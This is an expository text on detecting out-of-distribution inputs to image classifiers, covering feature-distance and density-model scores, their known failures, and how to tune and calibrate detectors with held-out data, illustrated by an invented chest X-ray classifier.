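Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's features are from the nearest class. They calculate the mean feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the closest mean:

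$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix makes a deviation count for less in directions where ordinary images vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 2 in the first adds $2^2/4=1$ to the score, and the same deviation in the second adds $2^2/0.25=16$. This weighting is sensible if the features of each class form a cloud of roughly the same elliptical shape, as the method assumes.

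Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the softmax score detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Combining distances from several layers and slightly altering each input raised this to 96%. Both additions have parameters to tune, and altering the inputs requires an extra backward pass for every image.

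*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the assumption about the shape of the clouds. The method scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from a new image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert u(x)-u_{(k)}\rVert_2,\qquad u(x)=\frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert_2}.$$

Here $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training vector. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to isolated training images than the nearest-point distance used in the area of applicability. The scaling discards the length of the feature vector, so two images whose feature vectors differ only in length get the same score.

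### Choosing among the scores

The table compares the scores for the invented X-ray classifier. It assumes 1,024 features, 100,000 training images and four bytes per number.

| Score | Access needed | Data for fitting | Extra memory | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Class probabilities | None | None | Works with almost any classifier and also picks out likely errors |
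| Maximum logit | Logits | None | None | Copes with many similar classes |
| Energy | Logits | None | None | Uses the overall size of the logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features | Labelled training images | About 4 MB | Can detect changes that leave the outputs the same |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | Features | Training images, labels not needed | About 410 MB | Makes no assumption about the shape of each class |

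The nearest-neighbour score is also the slowest to compute. An exact search compares each new image with all 100,000 stored vectors, which takes about 100 million multiplications. This is fast enough for 500 images a day, but may be too slow for a camera that produces 30 images a second.

All five scores need held-out images to set the threshold, but the 999 calibration images are too few to fit the Mahalanobis score as well. Once the ten class means are subtracted, the images' feature vectors span at most 989 directions, so a covariance matrix for 1,024 features would have no inverse. The developer therefore has to fit the score on the training images, but should still set the threshold on the calibration images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets a nearest-neighbour threshold at a quantile of the distances within the reference dataset itself.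 If that dataset is the training set, the threshold may be too low, because networks often place training images closer together than new images from the same source.

Held-out data can also be used to fit the score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) fits an Isolation Forest to a network's softmax probabilities on validation images. This algorithm splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to isolate it. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 across five classifiers, the same as the maximum softmax probability, but the two scores differed widely on individual classifiers. The forest did better on a classifier of 196 car models (0.78 versus 0.66) and worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs (0.71 versus 0.86).

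How closely the OOD inputs resemble the training data can matter more than the choice of score. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text. The softmax score separated tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

### The "wrong questions" objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that replacing an unsatisfactory score with any other of this kind, as developers normally do, cannot fix the underlying problem. Output scores measure whether the model is uncertain about which known class to choose, and feature scores measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution.

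In one demonstration, they trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its three classes, but the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from ID images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had rewarded features that separate cats from vehicles but not cats from dogs, so the features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. The unlisted lung disease in the invented example could overlap with pneumonia in the same way.

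To find out how common such overlap is, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ImageNet features from those of a known OOD dataset. The OOD datasets were textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains object classes outside the 1,000. Even with labelled OOD examples, which a real detector never has, the oracle could not clearly separate held-out examples from the harder datasets. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some of the overlap, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. The result is still strong evidence that much of the needed information is missing or hard to extract.

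In a second experiment, they looked at information that the features do contain. Using both ID and OOD images, they found the directions in which the features varied most and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the useful directions differed between OOD datasets. In one network, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of the other two. A developer with only ID data would not know which directions to keep.

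Output scores also did poorly on ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. These photographs are ID, but a network has good reason to be uncertain about them, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were often confident about pictures of striped textures, an OOD class, and the output scores did no better than chance on them. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, every output score tested had an average FPR95 above 60%.

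### Probable errors and larger models

The objection matters less if the developer mainly wants to catch mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the softmax score to separate correctly classified test images from misclassified ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. A difficult X-ray from one of the original hospitals may deserve a second reading even though it is in-distribution, and an uncertainty score is a reasonable way to find it. The same score helps much less when the classifier confidently labels a new disease as pneumonia. In a similar case from Li and colleagues, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

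Another reply is that large pretrained models may have features that separate more kinds of input. Li and colleagues' results partly support this. With the softmax score, FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77% for ResNet-50, a fairly small network, and 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet images. But even for the large model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below 100%, and the best practical score did worse than the oracle.

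Some of the gain from pretraining may also come from familiarity with the test images. Among 54 models, those pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, but ImageNet-OOD consists of images from that larger collection. Such pretraining is useful if the data include the kinds of input that will turn up later, but this result doesn't show that the same model would detect images from an unfamiliar scanner.

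Ensembles use disagreement between several trained networks as a sign of unusual input. More generally, Bayesian methods try to measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, whereas OOD inputs do not disappear. They tested this with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, detection got worse and the layer's advantage over an ordinary layer with fixed parameters shrank toward zero. They did not test ensembles of separately trained networks, so for ensembles the objection rests on the theoretical argument.

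*Outlier exposure* adds OOD examples to the training data and trains the network to give all classes equal probability on them. It can work very well on benchmarks. Liu and colleagues used a related method, training a CIFAR-10 network to give high energy to a huge set of web images, and its average FPR95 fell from 33% to 3%. In Li and colleagues' test, outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets with new classes but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently collected images of the known classes. The X-ray developer's classifier could therefore detect more unlisted diseases but make more mistakes on familiar ones at the third hospital.

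Diers and Pigorsch's results also show how much the choice of outliers matters. They trained a second classifier to separate a network's outputs on validation images from its outputs on photographs of food. For a network that classifies car models, this raised the average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99 on six other OOD datasets. For a CIFAR-100 network, it lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images, which are near OOD, from 0.84 to 0.70, so a developer who had tested the method only on the car network would have been misled about the CIFAR-100 one.

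### The Invisible Gorilla effect

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that OOD detection usually worked better when a small foreign object in an image (an "artefact") resembled the region that matters for the diagnosis. Researchers usually expect OOD inputs to be harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

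The study tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks of skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial products. For the skin benchmarks, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, using images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They tested detection on images with ink or colour charts, and grouped these artefacts by how close their colour was to the average lesion colour, a reddish brown. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

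Red and black ink might appear on different kinds of photograph, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts digitally while preserving their texture. Most methods still did better on the lesion-like colours. In an experiment with chest X-rays, the researchers also changed the important region. Networks learned to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and the OOD images contained a small square of varying brightness at a random position. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% as the square went from bright to dark. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones. This reversal is the best evidence that the effect depends on what the network learned and not just on which squares are easy to see.

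On the real skin images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points from similar to dissimilar artefacts for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for output-based ones. A method with a smaller drop can still be the worse detector. On colour charts with dissimilar colours, seven of the 17 feature-based methods had an AUROC above 0.90, while none of the 13 output-based methods exceeded 0.77. These figures are for each method's best setting, so a developer who has to choose settings without the OOD images should expect lower AUROCs.

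Clipping activations with ReAct didn't remove the effect either. For ink on metal nuts, ReAct's AUROC was 0.59 with similar colours and 0.46 with dissimilar ones, almost the same as the softmax score's 0.59 and 0.45. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC dropped from 0.71 to 0.37. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because there were only 16 images of inked nuts.

Missing the dissimilar artefacts could let errors through, because the skin classifier was about 20 percentage points less accurate on images with purple ink and 9 points less accurate on those with black ink. Anthony and colleagues attribute the missed detections partly to how feature scores treat variation. The feature directions that changed most with an artefact's colour tended to be those in which ordinary images already varied a lot (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis score gives little weight to deviations in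 such directions, so a large change of colour may barely raise it.

One remedy, randomly changing colours during training, helped some methods and hurt others, and its strongest version lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. A second remedy, removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features, was more reliable. These directions were chosen using colour charts, and removing them narrowed the gap between similar and dissimilar ink colours for several feature-based methods.

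This result is more hopeful than Li and colleagues' finding that useful directions do not transfer between OOD datasets. However, ink and colour charts are closely related, since both add coloured objects to the same kind of photograph. To use the remedy, the developer would also have to collect or create artefact images in both similar and dissimilar colours. For the invented X-ray classifier, the developer could add bright and dark marks to held-out images and check whether the detector finds both.

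## Scoring an input by its probability under a density model

Because a classifier's features can miss an unlisted disease or a new scanner, some detectors use a *density model*, which doesn't depend on the classes. It estimates the probability density $p(x)$ of the inputs themselves, and the detector flags inputs with a low density. The score is

$$s_{\text{density}}(x)=-\log p(x),$$

and held-out inputs supply the threshold, as with other scores. Christopher Bishop proposed this check for neural networks in 1994, long before anyone could fit a good density model to images.

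The simplest density models work best with few variables. A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump of probability on every training example and averages the bumps. A *Gaussian mixture* adds up a limited number of Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. The Mahalanobis score comes from a mixture with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance.

Neural networks can model the density of whole images. An *autoregressive model* predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A *normalizing flow* learns an invertible function $f$ that turns images into vectors with a standard Gaussian distribution $p_Z$. The density of an image is then

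$$p(x)=p_Z(f(x))\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. A *diffusion model* learns to predict the noise in images to which random noise has been added. Its predictions give the gradient of the log-density, and numerical integration turns this into an estimate of the log-density itself.

### Higher likelihoods for the wrong images

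Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that these models can fail badly. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood (density) it assigned to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

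| Training data | Held-out images of the same kind | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A threshold that flags the least likely 5% of CIFAR-10 images would miss most of the house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with an autoregressive model and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and estimates a bound on their likelihood. The problem was present throughout the flow's training, so stopping early would not have helped. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

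### Competing explanations

Images of house numbers are smoother and less varied than CIFAR-10 images, and Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to this lower variance. The effect also appears with a single variable. Suppose the ID values have a standard Gaussian distribution, which the model fits perfectly, and the OOD values have the same mean of 0 but a variance of 0.25. The model's average log-density is −1.42 for the ID values and −1.04 for the OOD values, because the OOD values cluster more tightly around 0, where the ID values are densest.

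*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and colleagues, 2021) splits the average log-likelihood of a dataset with distribution $q$ into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)]=-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-H(q).$$

The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from the model's distribution, and the entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the data are. In the one-variable example, the mismatch lowers the OOD average by 0.32, but the lower entropy raises it by 0.69. Simple data can therefore have high likelihoods even when they match the model poorly.

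The architecture also matters. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined flows whose layers transform some pixels using values computed from the others. The likelihood is high when the network predicts the transformed pixels well, and it can often do so by copying their neighbours. This works on almost any natural image. A flow trained only on clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits. When the researchers restricted the capacity of the networks inside the layers, the clothing flow gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change to a flow trained on faces narrowed the gap between house numbers and faces, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood.

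Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to estimation error. They argue that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so the true density of a house number is zero and a model that gives it a high density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that this argument rests on a fragile assumption, because adding even a little Gaussian noise to the data would make every image possible.

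Even if Zhang and colleagues are right, the error can be too small for held-out data to reveal. Suppose a model draws from the CIFAR-10 flow 99.9% of the time and from a flow trained on house numbers 0.1% of the time. Its log-likelihood for a held-out CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.0015 bits lower than that of the CIFAR-10 flow alone. But the house-number flow averages 2.057 bits per dimension on its own test images, and the 0.1% weight lowers their log-likelihood by only 10 bits per image. House numbers would therefore still have a log-likelihood about 4,300 bits higher than CIFAR-10 images. The explanations are compatible because low entropy lets a tiny amount of misplaced probability produce a very high density, while the architecture influences where that probability goes.

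### Typical inputs and the densest point

In many dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can be very unlike its samples. A standard Gaussian with $d=1{,}000$ independent variables has the log-density

$$\log p(x)=-\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi)-\frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

The squared distance from the centre, $\lVert x\rVert^2$, is a sum of 1,000 terms that each average 1, so samples lie about $\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx31.6$ from the centre, nearly all between 29 and 34. The log-density is about $1{,}000/2=500$ nats (natural-log units) higher at the centre than at a typical sample, which makes the density about $e^{500}$ times higher. Samples still practically never fall near the centre because there is so little volume around it. The volume at distance $r$ grows as $r^{999}$, which outweighs the falling density until $r$ reaches about 31.6.

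A low-density threshold would treat the centre as the most normal point of all. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, instead flag inputs whose log-density is unusually low *or* unusually high. For a batch of $M$ inputs, their score is

$$s_{\text{typ}}=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|,$$

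where $\hat H$ estimates the model's entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over its own samples. For one input from the Gaussian above, the score is $\frac{1}{2}\bigl|\lVert x\rVert^2-1{,}000\bigr|$. It is 500 at the centre and usually below 58 for a sample.

Held-out data sets the tolerance:

1. Calculate $\hat H$ as the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. Nalisnick and colleagues found that this worked better than an average over images generated by the model.
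2. Draw $M$ held-out images at random, with replacement, and calculate $s_{\text{typ}}$ for the batch.
3. Repeat this many times and take a high percentile of the results, such as the 99th, as the tolerance.
4. Flag any new batch with a larger score.

As with nearest-neighbour distances, using training images in the second step could make the tolerance too low. In the 2018 experiment, the flow needed 3.386 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 training images and 3.464 for test images, a difference of about 240 bits per image. If the tolerance were set using training images, every large batch of ordinary new images could trigger an alarm.

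With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. It flagged 1% of CIFAR-10 batches at both sizes. CIFAR-100 photographs are much closer to CIFAR-10, and the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even with 150 images in each. A flow trained on faces gave CIFAR images nearly the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, so no test of the average likelihood could separate them.

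An odd input can pass a typicality test. In the Gaussian example, a point with all 1,000 coordinates equal to 1 has $\lVert x\rVert^2=1{,}000$ and so a typicality score of zero, although no real sample would look so regular. Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice among the many sets that contain most of the probability. They suggest that typicality tests may work because they compensate for errors in the model.

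### Ratios against a background model

Another remedy is to compare two density models, which requires a guess about the OOD inputs. If $p_{\text{bg}}$ is a *background model* of more general data, the score is

$$s_{\text{ratio}}(x)=\log p_{\text{bg}}(x)-\log p(x).$$

An input scores high if the background model gives it a higher density than the model of normal inputs does. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a method by Ren and colleagues based on the idea that an image's background dominates its likelihood. The method trains the background model on perturbed copies of the training images, so that common background patterns largely cancel in the ratio of the two densities. This assumes that OOD images share the background of the training images but differ in content. The method could work for the unlisted lung disease in the invented X-ray example, but it could miss a new scanner that changes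 the contrast everywhere, because that might affect both densities similarly.

Serrà and colleagues correct for simplicity instead. They compress the image with ordinary software, measure its length $L(x)$ in bits, and calculate

$$s_{\text{complexity}}(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x).$$

Suppose an ordinary X-ray takes 3.0 bits per pixel under the density model and 3.8 after compression, while a nearly blank image takes 2.0 and 2.1. The likelihood alone makes the blank image look more normal. Subtracting the compressed size gives scores of −0.8 and −0.1 bits per pixel, so the blank image now looks more unusual. A compressed length of $L$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, so the compressor is a background model too. The correction relies on the density model predicting OOD images little better than a general-purpose compressor does. This may not hold for an X-ray with one unfamiliar lesion,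 because the rest of the image is familiar.

A likelihood ratio gives the best possible detector when the background model matches the actual OOD distribution, but it can do worse on other kinds of input. In an example from Li and colleagues, the ID values have a mean of 0, the OOD values have a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. A perfect model of the ID values ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. The ratio also uses the OOD distribution, so it ranks inputs by the value itself and has an AUROC of 0.92. A density model with its mean far below 0 would produce almost the same ranking as the ratio, even though it would fit the ID values very poorly.

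### A change of coordinates can reverse the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection, which holds even for a perfect model in one dimension. Density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it depends on how the data is recorded.

Suppose the brightness $x$ of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and has the density $p(x)=2x$, but software stores $z=x^3$ instead. The change is reversible, but it stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. The density of $z$ is $2x$ divided by the derivative $3x^2$, or $2/(3x)$.

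| | Dark pixel ($x=0.3$) | Bright pixel ($x=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Density of $x$ | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Density of $z=x^3$ | 2.22 | 0.74 |

The dark pixel is more unusual in the first row, and the bright pixel is more unusual in the second. If the software stored $x^2$, every pixel would have a density of 1, so neither the density score nor the typicality test would distinguish between them. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any ranking of inputs, some reversible change of coordinates gives densities in that order.

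Developers don't choose coordinates to defeat their own detectors, so the theorem can't be used to predict how often density scores fail. But cameras and scanners do change the coordinates when they correct brightness, so a developer has to justify the representation as well as the density model. A ratio of two densities stays the same when the coordinates change, because the derivative from the change of variables appears in both densities and cancels. With a uniform background model for $x$, the density ratio $p/p_{\text{bg}}$ is 0.6 for the dark pixel and 1.8 for the bright one in either set of coordinates.

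### Density models on pretrained features

Density models can be fitted to features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to 1,792 features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The flow for CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.73, whereas pixel likelihoods do worse than chance on this pair. Flows fitted to the features of faces or house numbers had AUROCs close to 1 on the other datasets. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) found that classifier errors on familiar kinds of image also tended to occur where feature density was low.

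Recent detectors follow the same approach. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) fits a small flow to features from an existing classifier, and *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) models the features with a diffusion model.

A density model can fit ID data better without detecting OOD inputs better. Li and colleagues modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix. As they did so, the fit to ID data got worse but OOD detection steadily improved. They also trained flows of several sizes on the pixels of face images and found no strong association between the likelihood a flow gave ID images and how well it detected CIFAR-10 images. So a developer who picks the density model with the best held-out likelihood may pick a poor detector.

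Held-out data also doesn't show whether OOD inputs will have unusually low or unusually high likelihoods. *FlowGuard* (2026), which detects attempts to copy an intrusion-detection model by querying it, flags only queries with likelihoods below the range of legitimate validation queries. It warns that the direction to flag must be calibrated for the data and model. A developer without OOD examples could set both a lower and an upper threshold, but would then have to split the permitted false alarms between them.

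### Scores from diffusion models

Modern diffusion models generate excellent images, but their likelihoods still do not reliably detect OOD inputs. Li and colleagues found that the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer failed to detect OOD images. *EigenScore* (2025) attributes such failures to the weight that diffusion models often give to low-level statistics.

*EigenScore* therefore measures uncertainty in the denoising. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the method estimates how much they vary. They tend to vary more when the original image is OOD. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) combines the size of the gradient and a measure of the curvature of the log-density, and needs about a tenth as many passes through the network as earlier diffusion methods. Barkley and Culbertson report that it outperforms most diffusion-based detectors and comes close to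 the most accurate ones. These comparisons do not show whether a diffusion model detects more OOD inputs than a nearest-neighbour score on features the developer already has.

### When a density model is worth its cost

*Geometry over Density* (2026) reports that traditional detectors need 50,000 to 200,000 ID images and new training for each domain. The 999 calibration images in the invented example are enough to set a tolerance but too few to train such a model. If the classifier's features are available, the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score takes much less work to set up. Even among density models, *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) found a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix highly competitive with deep models on the standard image pairs.

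Density models are better suited to tabular data, where columns such as age or blood pressure already have a meaning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that normalizing flows gave higher likelihoods to in-distribution data than to out-of-distribution data on the tabular datasets they tried.

A generative model can also show *where* an image is unusual, which a single distance between features cannot. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* compared scans with their reconstructions and located anomalies that had caused a liver segmentation model to fail. The study suggests using an efficient feature-based detector to flag unusual scans and the generative model to locate the cause. In the X-ray example, a radiologist could then see whether the scan was flagged because of a pacemaker or the lung.

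A hospital might also want a density model because its vendor's software returns only a diagnosis, with no probabilities or features. It could train one on its own past images, but that model would detect departures from those images rather than from the vendor's training data. If the vendor's training data never included images from the hospital's scanner, the density model would still score them as normal because it was trained on them.

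## Dividing the data, and tuning and comparing detectors

A developer with several candidate scores still has to set their parameters, choose among them and find out how well the chosen one works. Each job needs data that the others have not used. In the invented X-ray example, the developer could divide the images as follows:

| Set | Job | Images in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting set | Train the classifier and fit the score, for example its class means | 100,000 ID images |
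| Tuning set | Choose parameters and compare candidate detectors | 1,000 ID images, plus OOD images or stand-ins for them |
| Calibration set | Turn the chosen score into a threshold | 999 ID images |
| Test set | Measure the false-alarm and detection rates once | 1,001 ID images, plus other OOD images |

All images of one patient belong in the same set, because two X-rays of the same chest can be nearly identical.

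### When one set does two jobs

Calibrating on the fitting set will usually make the threshold too low. Training raises the network's probability for the correct answer on each training image, and it often continues after the network gets nearly all of them right. The network is therefore more confident on these images than on new ones from the same hospitals. Suppose 5% of the training X-rays have a softmax score above 0.10, but 15% of new ordinary X-rays do. A threshold of 0.10 would then cause about 75 false alarms a day instead of the expected 25. This problem is extreme for the nearest-neighbour score, because a stored training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

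Using the same set for tuning and calibration does less damage. A threshold that flags 5% of 999 calibration images will flag about 5% of new ID images, give or take 0.7 percentage points. If the developer tries 20 settings on the same images and keeps the one that detects the most OOD inputs, the choice favours settings whose thresholds are low by chance. In the worst case, with 20 equally good settings and independent errors, the chosen detector's true false-alarm rate would average about 6.3%.

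Tuning on the test set can be much more misleading. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a variant of the softmax score, on a CIFAR-10 network. They first set a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, so that the percentage of OOD images the detector missed equaled the percentage of ID images it falsely flagged. They then used a single threshold that falsely flagged 5% of ID images.

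| OOD dataset | Missed with its own threshold | Missed with one threshold for all |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18.5% | 50.9% |

A deployed detector has one threshold for everything that arrives, so only the last column resembles real use.

### Why tuning seems to need OOD examples

Most detectors have parameters to tune. The nearest-neighbour score needs a value of $k$, ReAct a clipping level, and ASH the share of activations to remove. Two newer methods, VRA and PLF, reshape each feature with a piecewise linear function, which has three parameters in VRA and seven in PLF.

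A developer with only ID images has little basis for choosing between a detector's settings. The developer can calibrate any setting to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but can't tell from ID images how many OOD images it would detect. Benchmarks therefore supply a tuning set that includes OOD images. OpenOOD, for example, uses part of TinyImageNet to tune detectors for CIFAR networks and part of OpenImage-O, a photo collection, for ImageNet networks.

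The choice of tuning set can change which detector performs best. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several leading detectors on different OOD datasets from OpenOOD and compared their FPR95 on the benchmark's test sets. On both networks they tried, FPR95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors changed. A developer who picks the top method from a published table may therefore be relying on a result that depends on tuning images unlike any the detector will receive in deployment.

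### Tuning on held-out classes

Mondal and colleagues propose making the OOD examples out of the training data:

1. Pick $M$ of the $n$ classes at random and treat them as OOD.
2. Train a new network, of the same design as the original, on the other $n-M$ classes.
3. Draw a tuning set with equal numbers of images from the retained and excluded classes. Draw $S$ such sets.
4. Repeat the first three steps with $N$ different choices of classes.
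5. Search for the parameters $\phi$ that give the highest average AUROC over all the networks and tuning sets:

$$\bar A(\phi\mid M)=\frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\text{AUROC}_{ij}(\phi).$$

6. Do this for several values of $M$, draw fresh tuning sets, and keep the value of $M$ whose parameters do best on them.
7. Apply those parameters to the original network, which was trained on all $n$ classes.

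The averaging matters because one choice of classes could be unrepresentative. For example, a detector tuned only to separate trucks from animals may learn little about telling one animal from another. Choosing $M$ involves a compromise, because excluding very few classes gives a narrow picture of OOD inputs, while excluding many produces networks that differ too much from the deployed one.

There are also cheaper stand-ins that need no retraining. One is *Gaussian noise*, images in which every pixel value is random. Another is *adversarial perturbation*, which changes an ID image $x$ with correct label $y$ slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss $\mathcal{L}$:

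$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)\big).$$

Both have a strength to choose, and Mondal and colleagues chose it with the same resampling procedure. They then compared the three approaches on two CIFAR and three ImageNet combinations of network and dataset, with five or six OOD test sets each. For four of the detectors, this is the number of comparisons out of 27 in which each approach gave the highest AUROC:

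| Detector | Parameters | Gaussian noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| ASH | 1 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| VRA | 3 | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| PLF | 7 | 3 | 2 | 22 |

Held-out classes have the clearest advantage for the two detectors with more parameters, which can fit unrealistic examples more closely. PLF tuned on noise separated CIFAR-100 images from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing. Tuning on adversarial images raised the AUROC to 0.77, and tuning on held-out classes raised it to 0.79. For ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, Mondal and colleagues claim that held-out classes gave PLF its best result on all five test sets, but their table shows this for only three.

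A single parameter can matter just as much. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score separated ImageNet photographs from photographs of unfamiliar plants with an AUROC of 0.64 when tuned on noise and 0.86 when tuned with either of the other approaches. On CIFAR-10, all three approaches gave nearly identical results for this score.

Neither adversarial images nor noise was reliably the better substitute for OOD data. For PLF, adversarial images did better than noise in 11 of the 12 CIFAR comparisons, but worse on all five test sets for MobileNet-V2, a small ImageNet network. A developer without OOD data could not have known beforehand which would work better.

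Mondal and colleagues describe their method as generally comparable with tuning on OpenOOD's own tuning sets. On ImageNet, though, across five detectors and two versions of the dataset, tuning on held-out classes gave a higher near-OOD AUROC in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small margins, and a lower far-OOD AUROC in all ten. With PLF on ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.768 to 0.781 and the far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.919. This makes sense, because excluded classes from the same collection are near OOD. The far-OOD comparison also favours OpenOOD's tuning, because OpenImage-O supplies both the tuning images and one of the far-OOD test sets.

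The main computational burden is retraining. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks for CIFAR-10 (five values of $M$ with ten choices of classes each) and 30 for ImageNet-1K. They report about half an hour per experiment on a workstation and warn that the method could require a lot of computation for large language models or for networks that label every pixel. Results usually changed little with $M$. For ASH on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version, the average AUROC stayed between 0.884 and 0.893 as the number of excluded classes rose from 10 to 40. $M$ could therefore be fixed in advance, which would save most of the training.

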